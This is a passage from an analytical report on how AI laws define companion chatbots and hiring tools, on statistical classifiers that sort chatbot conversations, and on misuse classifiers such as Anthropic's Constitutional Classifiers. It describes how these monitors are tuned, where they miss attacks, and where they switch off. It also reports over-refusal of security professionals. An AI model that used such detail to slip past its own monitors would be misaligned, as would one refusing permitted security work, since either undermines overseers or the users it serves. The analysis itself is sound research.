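California's Senate Bill 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), signed in October 2025, relies less on the provider's description. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in natural language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions", so a company can't avoid the definition simply by selling its companion as a study helper.

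The company that makes the chatbot available to users in California must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users in danger to crisis services. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must disclose that it is AI. For users it knows are minors, the company must also provide break reminders at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, New York regulated companion chatbots earlier, but California was the first state to add protections specifically for young people.

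The law exempts a video-game character that can't discuss mental health, self-harm, sex or anything unrelated to the game. It also exempts a voice-controlled speaker that neither sustains a relationship nor tends to provoke an emotional response. For general assistants, the important exemption covers a bot that is "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance.

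A provider might advertise a general assistant for work, and most customers might use it to write and code, while some talk to it every evening and regard it as a friend. Such an assistant gives adaptive, human-like responses. If it remembers earlier conversations, it can probably sustain a relationship in the relevant sense, and the customers who befriended it are good evidence that it can meet social needs. The exclusion for work tools doesn't apply, because people don't use the assistant only for work. On a literal reading, it is therefore a companion chatbot, even for customers who have only discussed spreadsheets with it, and even if friendship accounts for a tiny share of its conversations.

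Legislators may not have intended this. A California Legislature analysis of the bill contrasts companion platforms such as Replika with "general-use models such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini". A provider could cite that contrast in court, and could also argue that meeting "social needs", which the law does not define, requires more than a friendly tone and a good memory.

But the bill's history suggests that the definition covers ordinary work tools. In July 2025, the bill excluded only customer-service bots, according to an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Lawmakers later added exclusions for productivity, research and technical assistance, which they probably would not have needed if the definition already left out such tools. VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter also warn, in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, that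 the definition is broad enough to affect seemingly innocuous assistants. The literal reading seems stronger, though a court could reasonably disagree.

The words "used only for" also require someone to determine how the system is actually used, which the rest of the definition avoids. Suppose an employer gives its staff an assistant for searching company documents, and one employee starts confiding in it. Read strictly, the exclusion no longer applies, but the employer may not know and has little incentive to find out. An employer that wants to be sure of the exclusion could have the assistant decline personal conversations, and an outsider could test whether it does.

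Californian users are better placed to enforce their law than New York's job applicants, because the users can see their own conversations and can sue. A rejected applicant usually sees neither the ranking nor what the recruiter did with it, and Local Law 144 gives applicants no right to sue.

### When the milder label is accurate

A mild label can be accurate. Vendors sell employers software for scheduling interviews and summarising CVs as well as for ranking people, and Local Law 144 covers only tools that help decide who advances. Some of the 373 employers without a posted audit in Wright and colleagues' sample presumably used no tools that the law covers.

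"Decision support" can also fairly describe what doctors do with a chatbot. In the interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany typically described forming their own view of a case before using a language model to look for diagnoses they had missed. "So I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one said. People are not always good judges of what persuades them, so these accounts are weaker evidence than a record of the trainees' decisions would be.

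Many wellness products are as harmless as they sound. In *FDA signals softer stance on health devices* (Pratt, 2026), the physician Jorge Nieva says the federal government does not need to regulate fitness trackers or apps that help people relax or sleep. A product classed as a medical device can face registration, manufacturing standards, incident reporting and review before sale. It would be hard to justify all of these requirements for an app that plays soothing music.

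A chatbot's medical ability may also affect people's decisions less than expected. In a randomised trial, 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios and chose what to do, such as calling a doctor or going to urgent care. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, those with a chatbot identified relevant conditions in about a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%. They did no better than the control group, which could use ordinary internet searches. Yet JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports that the models assessed the same scenarios accurately on their own. The trial shows that a regulator can't infer the effect on patients from the quality of a model's answers. The chatbots may still have influenced decisions, since they could have helped some people and misled others without changing the average.

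### Judging by evidence, effect or ability

The three approaches would treat the same systems quite differently, as the table shows. The comparison is based on the general principle behind each approach, not the exact wording of the laws.

| Case | Objective evidence of intent | Effect on the decision | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general chatbot ranks 200 CVs | Covered if the provider's examples or sales staff promote hiring | Covered if the order largely determines who gets an interview | Covered, along with almost every other chatbot |
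| Somebody asks a chatbot with a medical disclaimer about chest pain | Probably not covered, unless other materials or features invite medical use | Covered if the answer determines whether the person seeks care | Covered |
| A user treats a work assistant as a friend | Probably not covered, unless the provider promotes companionship | Unclear, because there may be no decision | Probably covered |

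Objective evidence is the easiest of the three for a regulator to collect against a dishonest seller. Advertisements are public, an inspector can attend a sales demonstration, and nobody has to read private conversations. This approach works well for a specialised product whose label contradicts everything else about it, but less well for a general chatbot. Counting the chatbot's functionality as evidence helps only a little, because the abilities of a system that can do almost anything are some evidence for almost any purpose.

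Judging a system by its effect on the decision comes closest to what matters to an applicant or a patient, and it avoids burdening people who accurately describe a system's role as minor. But it requires evidence from inside the deployer's organisation, and New York left employers to assess that evidence themselves. The same product can also have a different legal status in different offices, so a provider could not know its duties when it releases the system. This approach therefore suits duties on deployers better than duties on providers.

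A test based on what a system can do is the hardest to evade by rewording, and an outsider can often carry it out, but it covers far too many systems. If New York required a bias audit of every system able to rank applicants, every general chatbot in the city would need one, even those used only for recipes. California's rule is easier to defend because most of its duties are cheap and sensible for any system that talks to people. A plan for responding to suicidal users, for example, is worth having even in an assistant that nobody bought for companionship. Ability therefore seems a reasonable basis for light duties but a poor one for expensive duties designed for a particular use.

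For hiring, judging by effect still looks like the right approach, but New York would need to shift the burden of proof to employers. The city could presume that a ranking influences the decision unless the employer's records show otherwise. Useful records would include which CVs the recruiter opened, how many people she invited from the lower half of the list, and whether she wrote down her own assessment before seeing the chatbot's ranking. The German trainees say they work in roughly that sequence, and an employer whose recruiters do the same could prove it easily.

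## Usage classifiers: from conversation logs to statistics of use

A usage classifier is a model that assigns conversations or messages to categories of use, usually to produce statistics such as the share of a chatbot's traffic that concerns coding or schoolwork. Chatbot providers already have the text of their customers' conversations, but there are too many for people to read, so providers use a language model to classify them and then count the results.

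Anthropic's system, Clio, derives its categories from the conversations, while OpenAI's study of ChatGPT used categories that its researchers had fixed in advance. This choice affects whether anybody will notice a particular use, such as ranking job applicants.

### Clio: categories drawn from the conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic analysed a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of its chatbot, Claude. Clio works bottom-up, in four steps:

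1. A model reads each conversation and records several attributes. Some are simple counts, such as the number of messages. Others are short answers to a question, such as what task the user wants done.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then sorts the conversations into groups of close neighbours, often thousands of them.
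3. A model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description.
4. The model arranges the groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen themes and work down to the details.

In one public example, a user asked for a caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. Clio put the request in a group for social media captions, which it filed under social media content, within digital marketing. The largest heading was web and mobile app development, with just over 10% of the million Claude conversations.

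Clio also has privacy safeguards. The model leaves private details out of its answers and group descriptions. Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the original texts could identify a person or a small group, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions.

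The minimum size protects small businesses and villages, but it can hide uses that matter to a regulator. If one agency developed a surveillance tool through a single account, that use would not appear in the published statistics, even if the agency later used the tool to watch many people. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is unsuited to finding rare patterns and cannot prove that a pattern is absent.

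Whether Clio would reveal that recruiters are ranking applicants depends on what the model is asked in the first step. If it records what task the user wants done, the request about 200 CVs might be grouped with other requests for summaries. If it records whether the user wants people compared or selected, such requests could form their own group. Analysts can try a different question cheaply, since a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

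What a classifier sees also depends on how the user supplies the material. *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (Anthropic, 2025) says that Anthropic ignored files and attachments in a later study with Clio. If the recruiter uploaded the CVs instead of pasting them, a classifier working this way would see only her short instruction and the chatbot's answer.

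To validate Clio, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 artificial chats on 20 known topics, in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about 18 harmful or unethical topics, such as making illegal drugs, the figure was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which also made the test chats worse. Reviewers read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate. Most errors were in long conversations about several subjects, where the summary left out some requests.

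These are good results, but Claude wrote each artificial chat to fit a single topic, and people's real conversations are often messier. An average over 20 topics is also a poor guide to how many conversations Clio would wrongly place in a rare category. Those mistakes matter a great deal when the percentage being estimated is small.

### Errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers

Anthropic also used Clio to check its misuse classifiers, which flag or block traffic that appears to break its usage policy. Claude gave each conversation in a random sample a "concern score" from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the average score in each group of conversations with the share that the misuse classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups, and the groups where they disagreed pointed to possible mistakes.

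The classifiers too often flagged innocent users, including people asking for help with their own CVs and job applications, programmers asking about security, and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The CVs are suspected to have triggered flags because they contain a lot of personal information, which is also common in attempts to target or track people.

In other groups, the classifiers flagged too few conversations. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a group about unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes.

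The researchers treated Claude's concern score as the truth, although Claude is also a fallible model. Its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with human scores in a check of 200 conversations, so they were a reasonable guide but could still have been wrong about some groups. The comparison does show convincingly that a classifier's errors can cluster. A count of apparent surveillance based on these flags would have been too high, mainly because of particular kinds of users, such as job seekers, and a larger sample would not have removed the error.

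### OpenAI's fixed categories

OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) works top-down. The researchers first defined 24 topics and grouped them under broader headings. A language model then used these definitions to choose a topic for each message. With a separate prompt, the model also sorted messages by what the user was doing. "Asking" meant seeking information or advice, "Doing" meant having ChatGPT carry out a task, and "Expressing" meant anything else. The researchers then added up the labels and published each one's share.

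According to United Nations University, Practical Guidance was the largest category in June 2025, with 29% of messages. Seeking Information had grown from 14% to 24%, while Writing had fallen from 36% to 24%. Fixed categories work well for measuring such trends because a category such as Writing keeps the same definition from year to year. OpenAI now publishes ongoing figures by topic, covering early 2025 to the third quarter of 2026.

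But a fixed list includes only the categories researchers thought of in advance. The Practical Guidance category includes questions about both symptoms and religious practice, and a regulator can't separate them using the published totals.

Researchers usually validate a top-down classifier by comparing its labels with those of human readers. A common measure of agreement is kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) report a kappa of 0.605 among two people and a model sorting conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot by purpose, such as schooling, paid work or leisure. Daepp and Slaughter describe this as comparable to or better than the agreement in similar earlier work, including OpenAI's study, so OpenAI's labels were probably only moderately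 reliable.

Part of the problem is that a conversation may have no single correct label for a classifier to find. Daepp and Slaughter's two human readers agreed with each other on 69.8% of conversations, and one of them agreed slightly more often with the model than with the other reader.

Their classifier also improved substantially when the model first read a summary of everything the user had discussed in the sample. This would help with the recruiter, whose request for summaries looks quite different next to conversations about interview questions and rejection letters. But the provider would have to link each person's conversations, which many users would dislike.

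Microsoft's study of its workplace chatbot, *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), mixed the two designs. It combined categories that software drafted from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, with categories from product managers. The classifier then labelled one randomly chosen message per conversation, using three others as context. If a recruiter asks for summaries, corrects two names and then asks for a ranking, the conversation's label may depend on which message the software picks.

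### Donated conversations from four countries

OpenAI and Anthropic publish totals but not the conversations behind them, so outsiders can't check how the classifiers sorted a particular case. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (which has the same main title as OpenAI's paper), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) avoided this problem by paying 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. A script on each person's own device removed names and contact details before donation. The 202,590 donated conversations date from December 2022 to February 2026.

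The researchers first applied OpenAI's topics and got results very similar to OpenAI's. Practical Guidance accounted for 28.8% of conversations, Seeking Information for 22.0% and Writing for 21.5%. They then grouped each country's conversations bottom-up, much as Clio does, and found large differences that had not shown up under OpenAI's topics.

| | India | Nigeria | Brazil | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
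| Personal use, as a share of conversations | 61.5% | 55.0% | 63.7% | 55.4% |
| A prominent local use | Health and wellness, 8.0% | Current affairs, 7.0% | Health and wellness, 9.2% | Urdu–English translation, 7.2% |

Self-reflection and emotional conversations made up another 5.5% in Brazil but were not among the top 15 groups in any other country. Religious questions were prominent only in Nigeria and Pakistan.

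The donated conversations also differ from OpenAI's figures on the share of work. In India it was 18.5%, compared with the 27% that OpenAI reported worldwide. The sample is a more likely explanation for most of this difference than the classifier, which agreed well with a human reader (a kappa of 0.82) and most often erred by labeling personal conversations as work. The participants came from Clickworker, a site for small paid online tasks, and many were students. Few had salaried office jobs, so the figures describe this group rather than the populations of the four countries.

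The share of conversations that the classifier labelled as Expressing rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth in each country by the end of the period. Among 449 long-term users, the share was also 13.7 percentage points higher in their last three active months than in their first three.

The trend may well be real, but the level is almost certainly too high. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had narrowed OpenAI's definition to sharing emotions, statements or reflections. When one of them labelled 194 conversations by hand, the hand labels matched only 35% of the classifier's Expressing labels. The classifier often applied that label when someone described a personal situation and then asked for help. For example, a student might mention exam stress before asking whether it is sensible to work only near deadlines. In a further reading of 100 expressive conversations per country, almost all contained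 such a request.

### Correcting a share for classifier error

Researchers can correct a classifier's estimate of a category's share of conversations if they know how often the classifier errs in each direction. Sensitivity is the share of conversations truly in the category that the classifier places there. Specificity is the share of conversations outside the category that it leaves out. The false-positive rate is 1 minus specificity.

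The observed share combines correct and incorrect placements:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a classifier places 2.9% of conversations in a category and has 90% sensitivity. The table shows the rounded counts this would imply for 100,000 conversations at two levels of specificity.

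| | Specificity 99% | Specificity 97.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations placed in the category | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Correctly placed there | 1,920 | 410 |
| Wrongly placed there | 980 | 2,490 |
| Missed | 210 | 50 |
| True share | about 2.1% | about 0.5% |

The true share is more than four times as high in one column as in the other, although specificity differs by only 1.5 percentage points. This happens because almost all the conversations are outside the category, so even a low false-positive rate produces many errors. At a specificity of 97.1%, false positives alone could account for the whole 2.9%.

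The 2.9% figure comes from Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), which classified about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025, enough to make random sampling error negligible. To validate the labels, three people read 100 conversations that users had agreed to share. They agreed with Claude on the type of emotional conversation 84.3% of the time. Anthropic doesn't report sensitivity or specificity, and the agreement rate can't replace them in the formula because it combines false positives and false negatives.

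A validation set of 100 conversations would be too small to measure the classifier's false-positive rate. Even if all 100 lay outside the category and the classifier made no mistakes on them, the rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. To measure a rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, raters would need to label roughly 9,500 conversations outside the category, which would be cheap for a company of Anthropic's size.

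The classifier's specificity can't be much below 97%, because false positives alone would then have pushed the observed share above 2.9%. So if sensitivity is 90%, the true share must lie between zero and about 3.2%. Anthropic's headline figure could be far too high, but it could be far too low only if the classifier missed most of the conversations it was meant to detect.

For Expressing, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report a sensitivity of 78% and find that 35% of the placements were correct. Multiplying the observed 20% by 0.35 and dividing by 0.78 gives a true share of about 9%. This estimate is rough because it relies on a small set of labels and assumes that the error rates stayed the same over three years.

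A classifier's error rates can also change from one collection of conversations to another. Anthropic refined its definitions of emotional use on WildChat, but Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that WildChat greatly over-represents experienced users. By the end of the period they studied, 55.3% of WildChat conversations were requests to generate text, compared with 11.6% on Bing Copilot. A classifier that works well on WildChat may make different mistakes on ordinary traffic, so researchers need to measure its errors there too.

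### How common are emotional support and companionship?

*How People Are Really Using Gen AI* (Zao-Sanders, 2025), published in the *Harvard Business Review*, ranked 100 uses and put therapy and companionship first. They had been second a year earlier, behind generating ideas, according to IP CloseUp's *Harvard Business Review Research Finds the Top Use of Gen A.I* (2025). Yet Anthropic found that only 2.9% of Claude conversations were emotional by its definition, and that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. OpenAI's researchers classified about 2% of ChatGPT messages under relationships and personal reflection.

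Classifier error is very unlikely to explain this gap. Anthropic's classifier would have to miss at least 85% of emotional conversations for the observed share to be 2.9% when the true share is 20%. The studies more likely measured different things.

Zao-Sanders read online posts and counted those that described each use. People presumably post more often about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that shortened an email, but a later study suggests that the use of posts as a source explains less than one might expect. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found emotional support or therapy in 0.7% of posts on a large Reddit forum in January 2023 and 3.0% in November 2025. The 2025 share is close to Anthropic's figure, although it would be higher if the count excluded the many posts that describe no use.

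Emotional support may both rank first and make up only 2.9% of conversations. If 100 uses shared all activity, the average use would have 1%, so a use with 3% could easily come first. It can also rank higher if the ranking splits work into many entries but keeps emotional support as one. Zao-Sanders ranked uses by his qualitative assessment of their perceived usefulness and scale of impact, not by frequency alone.

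Users also differ between products. Claude is for adults, and Anthropic trains it to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay, so people who want an AI partner have good reason to use other products. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) shows that measured use can vary widely with the source of the conversations alone. The same classifier found roleplay or social simulation in 3.0% of conversations in the WildChat collection, 9.3% in LMSYS and 7.6% in ShareGPT.

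The unit of counting can change the result just as much. If three of 100 conversations are emotional talks of 40 messages each and the rest are requests of five messages each, the emotional talks make up 3% of conversations but about 20% of messages. OpenAI's share of messages is lower than Anthropic's share of conversations, so the length of emotional conversations can't be the main reason the two studies' results differ.

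Counting users gives a still higher figure. In Daepp and Slaughter's sample, 67.6% of users had at least one conversation about leisure and 58.3% at least one about schooling. People who mostly use a chatbot for work may ask it for comfort a few times a year. Those few conversations would barely affect Anthropic's percentage, but a survey asking whether people had ever sought emotional support would count every such person.

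Different definitions account for much of the remaining difference. Anthropic's category includes coaching and relationship advice, which make up most of the 2.9% and which many people wouldn't call therapy. It excludes writing tasks, roleplay with fewer than four user messages, and requests for medical information. Anthropic can also assign a conversation to several types, while OpenAI's classifier assigns each message a single topic. It may well label a request to draft a message to an estranged sister as Writing.

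The 2026 figures could easily make a change of definition look like a trend. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, filtered them for unique users, and looked for "personal guidance" in the remaining 639,000 or so. About 6% qualified, according to University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. That is twice the earlier 2.9%, but more than half of the guidance concerned health or careers, including whether to accept a job. Only 12% of it, or roughly 0.7% of all the conversations, was about relationships. These two figures can't show whether emotional use grew.

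The *Harvard Business Review* ranking has not moved closer to the companies' figures. Neodata's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* (2026) reports that therapy and emotional support came first again in 2026, in a sample of nearly 13,000 cases from Reddit, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube. In *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI*, Zao-Sanders (2025) recommends combining many sources to get a sensible view.

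Together, the studies suggest that emotional support and companionship make up a few percent of conversations with general chatbots, and more in some countries, and that they matter a great deal to some users. A small share can still amount to many conversations. Anthropic's 2.9% was 131,484 conversations in a sample covering less than two weeks on one company's chatbot.

### Outcomes and customers outside the logs

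Better classifiers would not show what people do with an answer after they close the chat. In Anthropic's study, users tended to sound slightly more positive at the end of supportive conversations than at the beginning. Anthropic cautions that this finding covers only the language in a single conversation and doesn't establish a lasting benefit. Users may sound more positive because the chatbot helped, or because they have finished describing the problem.

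People reading a conversation log can struggle to tell even whether the chatbot completed the task. Two people who judged this for Hicke and Tomlinson agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (kappa = 0.25).

Researchers can fill part of this gap by linking logs to other evidence. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) linked 187,093 conversations to users' answers on a standard depression questionnaire. According to the study, predictions from users' language may be too weak to justify screening people through their private histories. In the hiring case, researchers could link the recruiter's conversation to the employer's list of interviews.

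Providers could still get more useful information from their logs. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic lets outside researchers write fixed questions, which Claude answers for each conversation in a sample. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that a Stanford study in the pilot classed 12% of conversations with actionable tasks as high-stakes. The same method could count how often users ask Claude to compare or select job applicants. That count would come much closer to measuring function than a heading such as Writing does, and it would help people who design tests for hiring, but it would still cover only requests.

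The larger gap in these statistics is the customers they leave out. The published Clio results exclude Anthropic's business customers, including all API users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers only consumer plans and excludes the coding agent Codex and the products for companies and schools. OpenAI says that its figures therefore understate use at work and in education. Microsoft's workplace study includes some of this missing use, but only for Microsoft's own product.

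These exclusions are understandable, since business customers often pay for confidentiality, but they remove many of the uses that laws on hiring, credit and education address. An employer that ranks every applicant through the programming interface doesn't appear in these statistics, while a recruiter who tries this once from her own account may be counted under Writing.

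## Misuse detection: inferring a harmful purpose from requests

When a usage classifier miscategorizes a conversation, a published percentage shifts slightly. A misuse classifier acts on individual conversations, so its mistakes either block a legitimate request or let a harmful one through. Providers also monitor their APIs for abuse, so misuse detection covers some of the business traffic that the published usage statistics leave out.

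### From a written policy to a decision

A misuse classifier starts from a written policy on what the system may and may not help with. Developers can train a model on examples of allowed and forbidden requests, or they can give a general model the policy and ask it to judge each request. Either way, the classifier scores how likely a request or an answer is to break the policy. When a score exceeds a threshold chosen by the provider, the system refuses, stops its answer partway, or passes the conversation to a human reviewer.

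*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained classifiers to keep Claude from helping people make weapons. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and it restricts help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes examples of both permitted and restricted requests and answers, software translates and paraphrases them, and the classifiers learn from the results. One classifier checks the user's request, and another scores the answer as Claude writes it, so the system can cut the answer off.

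The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. For example, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the false-positive rate on longer conversations from the WildChat collection. The thresholds therefore depend on how many legitimate requests a provider is willing to refuse.

An early prototype, which the researchers had tuned to resist attacks, refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site. An improved version for chemical weapons refused over 95% of attacks of types not used in its training, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. The improved version increased the computation needed to run Claude by 23.7%. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, and the increase was more noticeable for questions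 about chemistry. A similar system with rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, so a broader policy can wrongly refuse considerably more requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a successor that needs much less compute. It judges each answer together with the request, because a harmful exchange can look harmless when a classifier reads the two separately. The system first screens exchanges with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude has already computed while writing, so this step adds almost no compute. A separate language model then examines only the suspicious exchanges, and the system combines both scores.

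In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system's refusal rate was 0.05%. The classifiers used about 2.5% of the computation of a system that runs one full classifier on every exchange, and 3.5% of that used by the previous generation. If the previous generation still added about 25% to the computation needed to run the model, the new one adds less than 1%.

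The drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% exaggerates the improvement, because the older system refused only 0.073% of production traffic in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison of the two generations. Resistance to attack seems to have improved more. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the newer system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older one, although a rate based on a single weakness is imprecise.

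Both systems apply rules that Anthropic wrote and trained into them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two downloadable models that take a policy and a text and return a judgement with the reasoning behind it. A company that deploys them can write its own policy and change it without retraining the models. OpenAI gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. An employer could similarly look for requests that compare or select job applicants, even though such requests need not be misuse.

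This flexibility comes with some loss of accuracy. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model got 46.3% of cases right in an internal test, compared with 43.2% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 model and 52.2% for an internal tool. A case counted as right only if the model matched the reference answer under every one of several policies. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. Reasoning about a policy is also slow and takes a lot of computation. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the content its internal tool should examine, but safety reasoning has still taken up to 16% of total computation in some recent launches.

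A classifier can detect misuse only in the traffic it runs on. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

### Why most flags for rare misuse are wrong

Serious misuse is rare, so even an excellent classifier's flags are unreliable. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier detects 95% of the harmful ones and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It correctly flags 95 conversations and wrongly flags about 10,000 of the other 9,999,900, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

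The general formula, with the base rate as the share of all conversations that are harmful, is:

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a single classifier with 95% sensitivity would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 105,000 for half of its flags to be correct. Adding a second stage is a more realistic way to reach that precision. The table is based on the assumption that this stage keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the incorrect ones.

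| | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | |
| Flagged by the first stage | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second stage | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, review takes about 840 hours with the first stage alone and about 15 hours with both stages. However, adding the second stage raises the share of harmful conversations the system misses from one in twenty to roughly one in seven.

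The assumption about the second stage is also demanding, because the 10,000 false alarms are the harmless conversations that most resemble misuse. Discarding 99% of them is harder than discarding 99% of ordinary conversations. It helps if the stages make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which is one reason combining the probe with a classifier worked well.

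The same arithmetic applies to their 0.05% refusal rate, which would mean 5,000 refusals among 10 million requests. If 100 of those requests were harmful, at most 2% of the refusals could be correct. The true share of harmful requests is not public and may be higher or lower. An occasional wrongful refusal is a small harm to accept to avoid helping someone build a biological weapon, but a provider that closed accounts on the same evidence would mostly punish innocent people.

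False alarms also affect some users more than others. Anthropic's earlier comparison with Clio found that its classifiers too often flagged users such as job seekers and programmers with security questions. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% across all traffic can have a far higher rate for chemists or security engineers.

A provider can tolerate more false alarms when a flag only queues a conversation for review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after replying. Claude records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

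A 1% rate would produce about 100,000 false alarms in the example, far too many to read, so the priority score matters more than the flag. The stronger classifier's judgments are also only a proxy for the truth, and the two classifiers could make the same mistakes. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

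The difficulty comes more from the rarity of misuse than from the classifier. If 1% of the 10 million conversations involved ranking job applicants, a classifier with the same error rates would flag 95,000 of them correctly and 9,900 other conversations wrongly, so about 91% of its flags would be right. A regulator who wants to know how often people use a chatbot for hiring therefore has an easier statistical problem than a provider looking for a handful of attackers, provided the text shows what the chatbot is being used for.

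Providers have not solved the harder problem of inferring a harmful purpose from requests. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

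### When defenders and attackers ask the same question

Better classifiers can't remove every error, because people with opposite purposes may send the same text. A request for a working demonstration of a software flaw may come from an engineer testing a fix or from someone planning to break into systems that don't have the fix yet. A classifier given only the text must score both requests the same, and can at best estimate what share of the people who send such a request mean harm.

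Suppose 1,000 people send the same request, and five of them are attackers while the rest are defenders. Refusing everyone is worthwhile only if the harm from helping one attacker outweighs the benefit of helping 199 defenders. It probably doesn't for a minor flaw in an obscure program, but it might for a flaw in software that hospitals rely on. The answer depends on how severe the harm would be and what attackers could easily get elsewhere, but neither factor helps identify the five attackers.

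Users can add that they have permission to test the system, but this is a label, and an attacker can write the same sentence.

Anthropic's weapons classifiers largely avoid having to infer the user's purpose, because they restrict content regardless of it. Few people with a legitimate reason to purify a restricted chemical need a general chatbot to explain how, so this approach blocks few legitimate requests. In computer security, however, content that could help an attacker is also part of ordinary defensive work. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, quotes Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security firm NCC Group, as saying that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. A suspected flaw may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration.

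Refusals can harm defenders most during an attack, when they have little time to rephrase a question or find another tool. In *The safety penalty*, a post from Cisco's threat research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams as they respond to incidents, while attackers work without such constraints.

Anthropic and OpenAI now refuse fewer requests from security professionals whose identity they have checked. But industry figures told InternetUA that the models are still inconsistent for these users, giving a full answer one day and a shortened one or a refusal the next. In response, some teams have switched to models they download and run themselves. Chris Thompson, the head of RemoteThreat, thinks the restrictions are pushing law-abiding specialists toward Chinese open models.

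These complaints come from people who sell security work, and they don't show how common wrongful refusals are. But such refusals plausibly give teams a reason to move to their own models, and the original developer can't classify requests it no longer receives, whether a team is defending a network or attacking one.

### A purpose spread over many requests

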